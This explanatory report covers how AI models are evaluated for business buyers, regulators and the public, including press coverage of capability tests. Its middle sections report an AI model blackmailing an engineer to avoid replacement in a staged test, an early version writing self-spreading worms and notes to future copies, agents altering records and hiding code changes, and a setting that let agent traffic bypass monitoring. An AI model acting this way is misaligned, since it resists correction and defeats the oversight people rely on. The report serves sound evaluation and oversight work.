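These gains depend on how attentive the checker is. If a clerk catches half the errors instead of 80%, the break-even rate for checking everything falls from 5.7% to 2.4%, which is barely better than with no checks. The wholesaler can measure the share of errors a clerk catches by planting a few wrong invoices.

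Checking also becomes expensive if the tool is often unsure. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) calculates what would happen if an automated text-labelling system sent its low-confidence items to people. On the median task, accuracy would reach 94.4%, assuming the people were always right. This would cost $31 to $625 per 1,000 items, depending on wages, compared with less than 3 cents for full automation. Those figures imply that people would handle more than 600 of every 1,000 items.

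*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes choosing which answers to check by weighing the harm an error would do, the cost of the review, and whether a reviewer could fix the problem, as well as confidence. In its test, with capacity to review a fifth of the answers, this barely beat ranking by risk alone on one measure. It did better on another, but that advantage depended on assumptions about which kinds of error reviewers could fix. The idea is sensible at least for a business that processes both $50 and $50,000 invoices.

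The $200 is usually the hardest number to estimate. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, take an average malpractice payout of $500,000 and estimate that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, which gives $333 per error. (They also give the figure as about $1,000, without explaining the difference.) The estimate counts only lawsuits, so a hospital that cares about patients who never sue should use a much higher number.

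They usually advise buying the most powerful model available, because mistakes tend to cost far more than the model. On hard mathematics questions, models that reason before answering were the better choice once a mistake cost more than a cent, or more than $10 if the user valued waiting time at $10 a minute. The models are from 2025, but the argument still holds. For the wholesaler, a model with an error rate of 1% rather than 1.5% is worth an extra $1.02 per invoice. A shop using AI to tag product photographs, where a mistake might cost 10 cents, would gain almost nothing from the same improvement.

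The sum also shows why a higher score can mislead. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, on factual questions without reference material. It found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. If a model answered 100 extra questions and got 90 of them right, the wholesaler would gain $360 from the right answers and lose $2,000 from the wrong ones.

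### Do public benchmarks predict results at work?

There is little direct evidence. The best test would compare models' benchmark scores with their error rates in many businesses, but nobody seems to have published a large-scale one.

*Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks* (2026) comes closest. It compares systems that make predictions from tables of data, first on public benchmarks and then on company data, and finds that the rankings differ markedly. Only AutoGluon kept a mostly consistent position. These systems aren't chatbots, and the comparison concerns accuracy rather than profit or time saved. But the rankings changed because company data have different statistical properties from the public sets, and the same could easily happen with invoices.

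*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) argues that standard scores can lead companies to the wrong models, because most office work for AI agents is narrow and repetitive enough for small models to handle. Its authors work for Kamiwaza, a vendor promoting its own benchmark, so a buyer should treat this claim as a hypothesis to test. The claim is compatible with Zellinger and Thomson's advice, which implies that the wholesaler should buy a small model if it makes as few mistakes on invoices as a large one.

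A ranking can also mislead by chance. Suppose ten models would each average 80% in the long run, and each is tested on 400 questions. Luck alone will typically give the top model about 83%. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and finds that inflated top scores and uncertain rankings are common across the benchmark families it examined. A firm that picks the leader on raw scores should therefore expect that model to do worse than its score suggests.

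Benchmark scores are also hard to apply because they are listed under a model's name, while businesses buy access through a particular service. *IBIB* (2026) points out that each service sets its own limits on answer length and the number of images, and may run the model at lower numerical precision, any of which can affect what the model can do. It found no documented case where a failure caused by a service's limits was counted against the model in a benchmark, but leaderboards don't keep the records that would reveal one.

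A buyer often can't check how a tester got a score either. Evaluation Cards, a website that collects published results, estimates that only about 3% of them come with full documentation of the test set-up. The site also separates developers' own results from independent ones, which is probably its most useful feature for a business without technical staff.

It is just as unclear whether benchmarks influence purchases. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied LM Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models. Over time, more models crowded near the top of the rankings and usage spread across more companies. That fits a market in which buyers follow rankings and find many near-ties, but buyers choosing on price would produce much the same pattern.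 *Demand for LLMs* (2025) describes apps in earlier OpenRouter data that use several models at once, which suggests that some developers don't simply pick the top one. Developers on OpenRouter can also switch models easily, unlike a company with a three-year contract. A leaderboard that published a wrong ranking and later corrected it would provide a better test, because the models themselves couldn't have caused any change in sales.

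*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes firms investing heavily in human review, attempts to break their own systems, and monitoring after launch because public benchmarks fall short. It argues that this is an expensive substitute for better public tests, because one company's results don't easily carry over to another.

### What European law requires developers to tell other companies

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations well and to meet their own legal duties. The developer can still protect its trade secrets. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

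The duty covers the software company in the example but not the wholesaler, which isn't integrating a model into anything. The wholesaler has to get what it needs through its contract.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents of the documentation for customers: intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters, formats, licence, technical requirements and information about the training data. Test results aren't on the list. The Act requires developers to document their evaluation results, but only for authorities that request them. The Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* also has no field for evaluation results, and gives customers the number of parameters only as a range.

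System cards are almost the reverse:

| Information | Annex XII minimum | System cards in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Required | Undisclosed for Fable 5 |
| Training data | Type, origin and how the developer selected it | A few general sentences |
| Test results | Not required | Most of the document |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Not required | Usually several tests |
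| Error rate on the customer's own tasks | Not required | Absent |

*Behold Mythos!* reports which details of Fable 5 are undisclosed. Anthropic may still have complied with the law, since a developer can send the Annex XII information to customers separately. A system card also serves a different purpose. The one for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and includes tests on legal and office work, but a buyer has to read carefully to see which results apply. OpenAI, for example, warns that its hardest safety tests use cases that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates on those tests don't represent ordinary use.

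A software company's most useful right may be the right to ask questions. Developers that sign the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) promise to answer customers' requests for further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for their own products. The developers must answer within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. A question such as "How often does the model misread a total on a scanned invoice?" seems to qualify, although the developer may not know the answer or may call it a trade secret. Signatories also promise to update the documentation for new versions and keep old copies for ten years.

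### Shared testing for US agencies

A large buyer can test once for many offices. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for the US government, evaluate models on USAi, GSA's shared AI platform. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says the two will develop ways to measure performance and security in agencies' real work. These will include guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring results afterwards. GSA says CAISI will also help it select and interpret benchmarks, and that the partners will write checklists for other agencies.

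*GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June and that GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year. At that scale, sharing should avoid much duplicated work on security and basic accuracy. Each agency still needs its own trial, because a model that summarises grant applications well may misread tax forms. The announcements include no pass mark and no guidance for agencies if a model does badly. CAISI would help private buyers too if it published the guidelines, since a small business could follow the same steps with its own documents.

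### FRAME's proposal to test AI in use

Even a good trial of a tool may not show what employees will do with it. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe a "decision-maker's dilemma", in which managers have to approve AI systems without dependable evidence of how people use them. Benchmarks show what a model can do in principle, while a pilot project shows what happened in one office, usually in a form that can't be compared with results from other offices. Schwartz and Waters's Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, aims to provide evidence that is both realistic and comparable.

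FRAME plans to have thousands of people do realistic tasks online with commercial AI systems. Software will record whether they use the AI's answer, override it or go back to their old method, and participants will describe what happened in their own words. Scripted chatbot sessions will cover the same tasks without human users. Comparing the two should reveal cases where a system does well in the scripted sessions but people spend half an hour correcting its work.

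The forum would then publish some headline figures in six areas: how much people use the systems, how they fit them into their tasks, differences between groups of users, early signs of harm, value to the organisation, and longer-term effects on society. Sponsors could pay for trials of their own uses and for more detailed results.

In the invoice example, the decision depends on the model's error rate, the $1.50 cost of each check, and the 80% share of errors that the clerk catches. A model test can measure only the error rate, but a FRAME trial could measure the other two.

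FRAME remains a proposal. Schwartz and Waters report no trial results and haven't settled the exact formulas for the measures. FRAME recreates workplaces instead of observing them, which protects company data but may miss how a clerk behaves on the 300th invoice of the day. Sponsors choose some of the questions, though the university's rules are meant to keep them out of the methods, analysis and publication decisions. A business could use the basic idea now by timing ten employees with and without an AI tool and recording every correction.

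### A procedure for buyers

1. Read the provider's evidence. The buyer should find out which version the developer tested, which safeguards were on, who ran the tests, and whether another model answers when a filter blocks a request. It should put any gaps to the provider in writing.

2. Run a local trial through the same service that the business will use, on past cases with known answers. If the tool makes no mistakes on 150 invoices, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 2%. But a tool with a true error rate of 1% would pass that test only about 22% of the time. With 1,000 invoices, the buyer can allow 12 mistakes and still keep the upper bound below 2%, and the same tool would pass about 79% of the time. A buyer comparing several models should test the winner again on fresh invoices, because the winner's curse affects private trials too.

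3. Set limits on what the tool can do. If a cap on payments reduces the cost of a mistake from $200 to $50, the break-even error rate rises from 2% to 7.4%. No tool that reads outsiders' documents should be able to change a supplier's bank details without a person's approval. The buyer should also check its insurer's conditions before giving the tool more freedom.

4. Monitor a random sample, and decide in advance when to stop. Suppose the wholesaler checks 200 invoices a month and switches the tool off if it finds six or more mistakes. It would wrongly stop a tool with a 1% error rate about 2% of the time, and would catch one whose error rate had risen to 4% about 81% of the time.

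5. Retest after any change to the model, its filters, the instructions or the connected software. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists two new versions since Fable 5, as well as a change to Fable 5's biology filters under the same name. The business should keep its trial invoices for this purpose and run them on a second provider's model as well, since Fable 5's customers lost access to it overnight in June.

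## How the press and public read dangerous capability findings

A business can try a model on a thousand of its own invoices before trusting it, but someone who hears on the news that an AI model blackmails people, or can break into almost any computer, has no similar way to check. That person still decides whether to use a product, what to let it do, how to vote, and what to ask of companies and politicians. A finding can improve those decisions, or make them worse if the person misunderstands it.

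Most news stories about dangerous capabilities start from a system card. The card covering Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, was 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of its predecessor, as Willison noted. The Mythos Preview card was 244 pages long, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The company selling the model writes the card and chooses most of the tests. Reporters can't repeat those tests, and they work fast. Axios and Fortune both covered the Opus 4 card within a day of the launch.

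Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what exactly a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Newspaper readers can ask the same questions if the story describes the test.

### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic described a staged scenario in which testers told the model to act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable but with the same values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values.

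When it had other options, the model tended to use milder methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The testers therefore built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced.

The same card calls such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", which is compatible with the 84%. The 84% is the rate in the scenario testers set up, and "rare" describes how seldom anything similar happened outside it. If one working session in ten million contained the same threat, the same kind of secret and no other way out, an 84% rate would mean about eight blackmail attempts in 100 million sessions.

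Some headlines made the test sound like a real event. Fortune's headline, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025), doesn't mention a test. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* was more misleading, since the engineer was fictional and nobody at Anthropic received a threat. The articles themselves were usually more accurate. Nolan's calls the test "fictional and highly contrived". The table compares Nolan's article with the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025).

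| Detail in the system card | Fortune | BBC | Axios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company or emails | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Instruction to consider long-term consequences | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Preference for milder methods | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Only two options left | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Blackmail in 84% of runs | "Most" | Dropped | "Multiple occasions" |

None of the three gave the 84% figure, so on this point their coverage was milder than the card.

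Axios also wrote that the model can conceal its intentions. In Anthropic's self-preservation tests, the model nearly always described its actions openly. Axios's claim better fits the findings of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested an early version and advised against releasing it. Axios quoted Apollo on that version's attempts to write self-spreading worms and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself, but ended the quotation just before Apollo added that these attempts would probably not have worked. Anthropic attributed most of Apollo's findings to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, a fault it says it had largely fixed by the launch.

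Most early coverage did not compare Claude with other companies' models, though the BBC quoted Aengus Lynch, a safety researcher, who wrote, "It's not just Claude." A month later Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 79% to 96% for leading models from several developers. Anyone who had dropped Claude for a rival because of the May headlines had probably gained nothing. A more useful question would have been whether an AI assistant needs to read private email or send messages without approval.

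*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes the research itself, comparing studies of AI "scheming" with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. It says that many claims rest on anecdotes and that studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions, but it doesn't argue that scheming is impossible. The blackmail test has a measured rate, which is better evidence than an anecdote. A good control would be the same scenario without the planned replacement. If the model still made threats, self-preservation would be a poor explanation. Anthropic's system card compares replacement systems with different values, which is only a partial control because the model faces replacement either way.

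### A perfect score on the same test

A year later, heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* described the blackmail problem as "now considered solved", because no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had resorted to blackmail in the test.

The post behind that story, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, is more careful. Anthropic found that training a model on scenarios much like the test can lower the blackmail rate without improving its behaviour elsewhere. This training brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from its training the model misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic has since used broader methods that did improve behaviour outside the test, such as training models to give thoughtful advice to users who face ethical dilemmas. But the company says its audits still can't rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic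 action on its own.

In a 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers looked more widely at simulated workplaces and found other problems. Agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. Someone who had stopped an assistant from sending email on its own would have no good reason to lift that restriction because of the perfect score.

### Mythos Preview in April and in June

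On 7 April 2026 Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of its three examples was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it.

About 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic kept the details secret. For many of the flaws it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will later let anyone confirm that Anthropic had the details in April. A hash can't show how serious a flaw is, so at first the public had to take most of the claim on trust.

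Commentators differed over how far to trust Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos. Thomas Friedman interrupted his writing about the war with Iran for a New York Times column, *Anthropic’s Restraint Is a Terrifying Warning Sign* (2026). The Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) called the model "a world-class hacker" but attributed the numbers to the company. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport objected that journalists had taken Anthropic at its word. He also suggested that Mythos might be an older model tuned to do better on a few benchmarks.

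In the first government test of Mythos Preview, AISI found that the model solved 73% of its expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, and sometimes took over an entire simulated company network. But the network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. The Decoder put the model's success in its headline, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, while Quinn opened with the uncertainty, writing that the "jury is still out". Both were accurate, but their readers probably came away with quite different impressions.

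Calling the model a hacker suggests that it picks its own victims, when the institute's testers had told it to attack. In May, Shah (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities", which could suggest that it had been improving by itself, but the institute had tested a newer version.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May gave outsiders more detail. In open-source software alone, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them. About 91% were real, and 62% were confirmed as high or critical. If the rest are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are that serious. "Thousands" was therefore right, but a reporter who used the model's own ratings would have overstated the number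 by about 60%. Only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers had been fixed, which probably mattered more to a hospital than the total number found.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills that most coverage had treated as one. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend at exploiting known flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage at finding new flaws was much less clear. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

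Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, one of the world's most heavily checked pieces of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. A reader who saw only this result or only the OpenBSD flaw would have the wrong idea of a typical result, because curl had already used several AI scanners and Anthropic had chosen its examples to show the model at its best.

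Some sceptics also judged Mythos Preview by the wrong version. Several early comparisons that put it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used a weaker internal version, not the one Anthropic gave its partners.

### Fear as marketing

Some critics think the alarm is part of the sales pitch. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus calls the routine "scare, hype, release" and traces it to 2019, when OpenAI described its model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release in full. Several of the people behind that announcement, including Dario Amodei, later founded Anthropic. Marcus had already argued in April, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors.

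A company has a commercial incentive to call its model too good at hacking for general release, because the claim also tells every head of security that the model works. Once their free credits ran out, Project Glasswing's members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* notes that a release did follow, with Fable 5 coming out two months after the Mythos Preview announcement.

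But an honest company might also have held the model back, built filters and then released it. The order of events can't settle the argument, so it is better to ask whether the claims were true. The claims about exploiting flaws held up well, and Marcus's "incrementally" looks wrong. The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'".

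The charge is harder to apply to the blackmail test, since few buyers want an office assistant that might blackmail staff. When Axios pressed Anthropic's executives about the test, Jan Leike, who led the company's safety work, said the results showed why testing is needed and that the company had ended up "in a really good spot". His answer is fair, but it also suits a company that markets itself on safety.

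A capability finding can be true even if it also serves as advertising. Outside testers can check what a company publishes, but they can't easily check what it leaves out. If developers publish alarming findings that make their models look powerful and withhold those that make the company look careless, the public will get a distorted picture from accurate reports.

### When the event is real

OpenAI's incident disclosures in 2026 were less flattering because they described agents that got out of the company's control. In June 2025, by contrast, Anthropic knew of no case outside testing in which a model had acted against its users as in the blackmail scenario.

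When readers see the results of a staged test, they know how many times the testers tried but not how often the situation would arise in ordinary life. An incident proves that something can happen under real conditions, but companies rarely say how many runs had no incident, so readers can't work out how often it happens.

The company also counts its own testing incidents. If California's complaint is right that OpenAI disclosed only about a third of them, anyone relying on the public number would have badly underestimated the problem.

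These incidents also make "it was only a test" less reassuring. The blackmail scenario had no real victim, but the July break-in at Hugging Face also began as a test. A reporter should ask whether the test affected anything outside its environment, and who confirmed the answer.

### Measuring what readers understood

A poll showing that people are worried about AI doesn't show that a system card caused the worry. In 2026 the public also heard about the July break-in, the sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 and warnings from the companies' own staff. Any of these could have caused a rise in concern after a new card.

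An experiment could test whether describing the set-up of the blackmail test changes how people understand a headline about it. Researchers would randomly assign people to see either the headline alone or the headline with a sentence about the set-up, then ask them whether a real person had received a threat. If 40% of the first group and 30% of the second said yes, the researchers would need about 360 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could also ask whether people would now change what they let an assistant do, which matters more than whether they feel alarmed.

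A developer or a government institute could run a smaller version of this on a draft before publishing it. If many readers think the model acted without instructions, the draft needs rewriting.

### What a usable public summary contains

Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, argues that a useful evaluation needs information about what the testers did, context for the result, and some action that could follow from it. For the public, that means describing the set-up, making a comparison, admitting the uncertainty, and reporting what changed and who checked. Both of this section's cases fit in a short table:

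| | Opus 4 blackmail test | Mythos Preview network test |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Invented company; the model could only blackmail an engineer or accept replacement | Simulated company network with no defenders; testers told the model to attack |
| Result | Blackmail in 84% of runs | Full takeover in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Comparison | More often than earlier Claude models; rivals' models later did much the same | 22 of 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model |
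| Uncertainty | Unknown how often ordinary use would create such a situation | True success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%; a bigger budget would probably raise it |
| What changed | Anthropic released the model and later revised its safety training | Anthropic had already limited access; the institute urged organisations to improve basic security |
| Who checked | Anthropic ran the test; Apollo Research tested an early version for related behaviour | UK AISI, a government body, ran the test |

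The institute's own post on Mythos Preview comes close to this. It gives the results and their limits in a few paragraphs, then tells organisations to install security updates and control who has access to their systems. Anthropic also publishes a short summary of the Claude 4 card, which includes the safeguards it chose for each model after testing.

The order of a summary also matters, because reporters on a deadline may read only the first sentence. The Opus 4 card gives the 84% figure a paragraph before it explains that the model had only two options. It would have been safer to put both in one sentence: "In a staged test that left it no other way to avoid being replaced, the model tried blackmail in 84% of runs."

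## Serving several decision-makers with one assessment

Security staff could act on UK AISI's Zero Energy results immediately. On 1 December 2026, the day the results came out, the NCSC told IT teams to reduce what they expose to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

Other readers could do less with the same result. For OpenAI's release committee, it came nearly three months after GPT-6 Astra's launch, and it showed nothing about the filters because the testers had switched them off. An export-control official would have wanted to know how open-weight models did on the same network, but AISI reported only on OpenAI's models and expects to test other developers' models later. A minister learned that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in and its successors always did, but nobody can calculate a rate of progress from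 results that go straight from never to always.

### A table of specifications

A designer can find such gaps before testing starts. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report AI tests, asks testers to state which decisions the results inform, which results would trigger which actions, who the audience is, and what uses to avoid. For tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, the seven readers' needs might look like this:

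| Reader | Question | Model version | Metric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release committee | Can it break hardened targets, and do the filters hold? | Safeguards off, then the release version | Any success on a hardened target; share of attacks that get past the filters | The company's own threshold |
| Regulator | Did the developer test and report as it had to? | The exact versions tested and released | Success rate when a second team repeats the tests | The developer's reported figures |
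| Minister | How long until attackers can take over a hospital network? | Successive models, all with safeguards off | Doubling time of task length | Time needed to replace old software |
| Export-control official | Would refusing a licence deny the buyer anything? | Safeguards off for weights; release version too for access | Gap in success rates | The best model the buyer can already get |
| Insurer | How much more will clients lose to attacks next year? | Whichever models attackers use | Number and cost of successful attacks | Last year's claims |
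| Business buyer | Will it find flaws in our code cheaply enough? | Release version, through the service on offer | Real flaws found, false alarms and cost | Present tools and staff |
| Voter | Do the candidates' plans fit the danger? | Any, if the summary says which | One result with its set-up | Earlier models |

| Reader | Acceptable error | Deadline | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release committee | Some false alarms, very few misses | Before launch | Full, including how the attacks worked |
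| Regulator | Small enough to rule out chance as the reason for a discrepancy | While a working copy of the model exists | Method, settings and every run |
| Minister | Small enough to tell four months from eight | Before the budget or the bill | One page with lead times |
| Export-control official | A few percentage points on the gap | Before the weights leave the country | Confidential scores, task by task |
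| Insurer | Perhaps a factor of two, covered by a higher premium | Before renewals | Scores by skill and type of network |
| Business buyer | Depends on the cost of a missed flaw | Before signing, and after each update | Public results, plus a local trial |
| Voter | The right order of magnitude | Before the election | Two or three sentences |

The readers can share the parts that take longest to build, such as the simulated networks, the scoring software and the timings of human experts. They can also share transcripts. If the testers keep every one, a regulator can recount the successes and a minister's staff can work out how long each took.

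Many of the test runs have to be separate. The release committee needs the model tested twice, while the export official needs the same tasks run on a competitor's model. Even the release version can vary between users, because OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk. The buyer needs a trial on its own code, and the insurer's claims data don't come from a model test.

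Separate scores for each skill are useful to more readers than an average is. On Irregular's shorter challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% at evading detection, up from 51%. A release committee would notice the higher exploitation score, while an insurer whose clients all pay for security monitoring might care more that the evasion score had hardly changed.

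### Conflicts between the readers

The release committee wants the highest score testers can get from a model, whereas the minister wants scores obtained the same way each year. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of one study, shows how much these scores can differ. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours, which rose to 10.5 hours when testers reran its failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens. At the study's recent doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase would look like about ten months of progress, even though the model hadn't changed. Some of the gain may have come from giving the model a second chance at each failed task.

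AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* handles this conflict fairly well. To compare the models with earlier ones, AISI used 70 of its 96 short hacking tasks and capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. It then ran all 96 tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens, and the open models still matched the same closed ones. This result makes the estimated lag more credible, although AISI says it probably slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

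Fresh tasks cause a similar difficulty. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from flaws published in the previous three months. A committee should trust the rebuilt version more. But if OpenAI rebuilds it every quarter, a rise from 39% to 50% could come from a better model or an easier set of flaws. To tell which, testers would need to run an older model on each new set as well.

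Keeping assessment details secret limits public checking. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, gives each AI system an overall grade for resisting jailbreaks but withholds its results by type of attack and type of harm. MLCommons treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm. It also decided not to publish the detailed results until it could attach margins of error. Both reasons are sound, but a hospital can't use an overall grade to find out which of two systems better resists requests for help with hacking.

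Publishing an assessment quickly conflicts with making it reproducible. UK AISI and CAISI updated their early assessment of Kimi K3 on 12 August, but the page has no list of changes, so someone who relied on the July version can't easily tell whether a figure has changed. An early result is good enough for decisions that people can easily reverse, such as installing updates faster for a month. A regulator seeking a fine should wait until a second team has repeated the test.

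Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn that a developer that shares incident reports or board minutes with outside evaluators may later have to hand them over in legal proceedings, and so may be reluctant to share them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) suggests safe-harbour rules to protect companies that report in good faith. Such rules should cover the report but not the conduct it describes, because otherwise developers could escape responsibility for almost anything by reporting it promptly. If a developer discloses that its filters were off for a year, a court shouldn't punish it for the disclosure, but should still be able to hold it responsible for operating without filters.

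### Three layers of reporting

Testers can ease some of these conflicts by writing more than one report. The testers and the developer keep the full record, including working attacks and every transcript. Officials and auditors get a confidential version that names the affected products and gives scores by task. The public version describes the set-up, the main results with margins of error, and what changed afterwards.

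Proposals differ on who should write the public version. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes that developers send sensitive results in full to government institutes, which would write the public summaries. At a minimum, developers would say whether a model had crossed a threshold. Charnock and colleagues propose that outside evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would say whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

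The second arrangement seems better where the evaluators have enough access, because it doesn't depend on a government's willingness to publish, which can end suddenly, as the halt at CAISI showed. Readers also learn very little from being told only whether a model is above or below a threshold. If the threshold is success in half of all attempts, models that succeed in 1% and 45% of attempts are both below it.

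Developers have already made some promises to give different audiences different levels of detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's policy of the time 90% for committing to share results with the government, staff, the board and the trust, and summaries with the public. But people who see only the summary can't tell whether the withheld details would change their minds, as METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring changed when it read the withheld examples.

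Evaluators working inside a company can do some of the checking for the public. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues recount that METR found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. A public summary could have described that monitoring at length without revealing the gap. But the public still has to trust METR, and the evaluators who later investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI couldn't question the model involved.

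Random checks could reduce the need for trust. Suppose a report has 100 redactions, and the developer made 20 of them to avoid embarrassment. An auditor who examined ten at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 20. The auditor could publish the number of improper redactions found without revealing the redacted text.

Headlines can still leave out the caveats, as they did with the blackmail test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) answers "Yes, in a test setting" and lists the limits in its first paragraph. But the headline of Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) translates as "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it", and doesn't mention that the test was a simulation. Five hours was also the fastest of the model's 12 runs,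 and the median was more than 15 hours. An institute that expects headlines should report the median first.

### Ten tester-weeks

Suppose an institute has ten tester-weeks to spend and three possible tests. Their values are expected losses avoided, from the value-of-information calculation.

- **Test A** sets a developer's newest model against a hardened network, for the release committee. It takes 5 weeks and is worth 12.
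- **Test B** adds the model to the minister's trend series. It takes 4 weeks and is worth 10.
- **Test C** sets the best free model against a hardened network, for the export-control official. It takes 5 weeks and is worth 9, but takes only 1 week if the testers reuse the network and scoring software from Test A.

| Choice | Weeks without reuse | Weeks with reuse | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | 9 | 22 |
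| A and C | 10 | 6 | 21 |
| B and C | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| A, B and C | 14 | 10 | 31 |

Without reuse, the institute should choose A and B, which are worth 22 together and leave a week unused. Reusing the tools built for A makes room for C as well, which raises the total to 31. A manager who ranked the tests one at a time might drop C because it has the lowest value per week on its own (1.8), even though it has the highest (9) once the testers have built the tools for A.

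The plan leaves no time for delays. If making A's tools reusable took one extra week, the three tests would need 11 weeks and the institute would be back to running only A and B. It should then ask its funder for an eleventh week, which would add 9 to the total.

The values add up only if each test gives its reader information the others don't. If the export official could already learn most of what C would show from A's results, C might be worth 3 rather than 9. C would still be worth running with reuse, because none of the other tests fits into the spare week.

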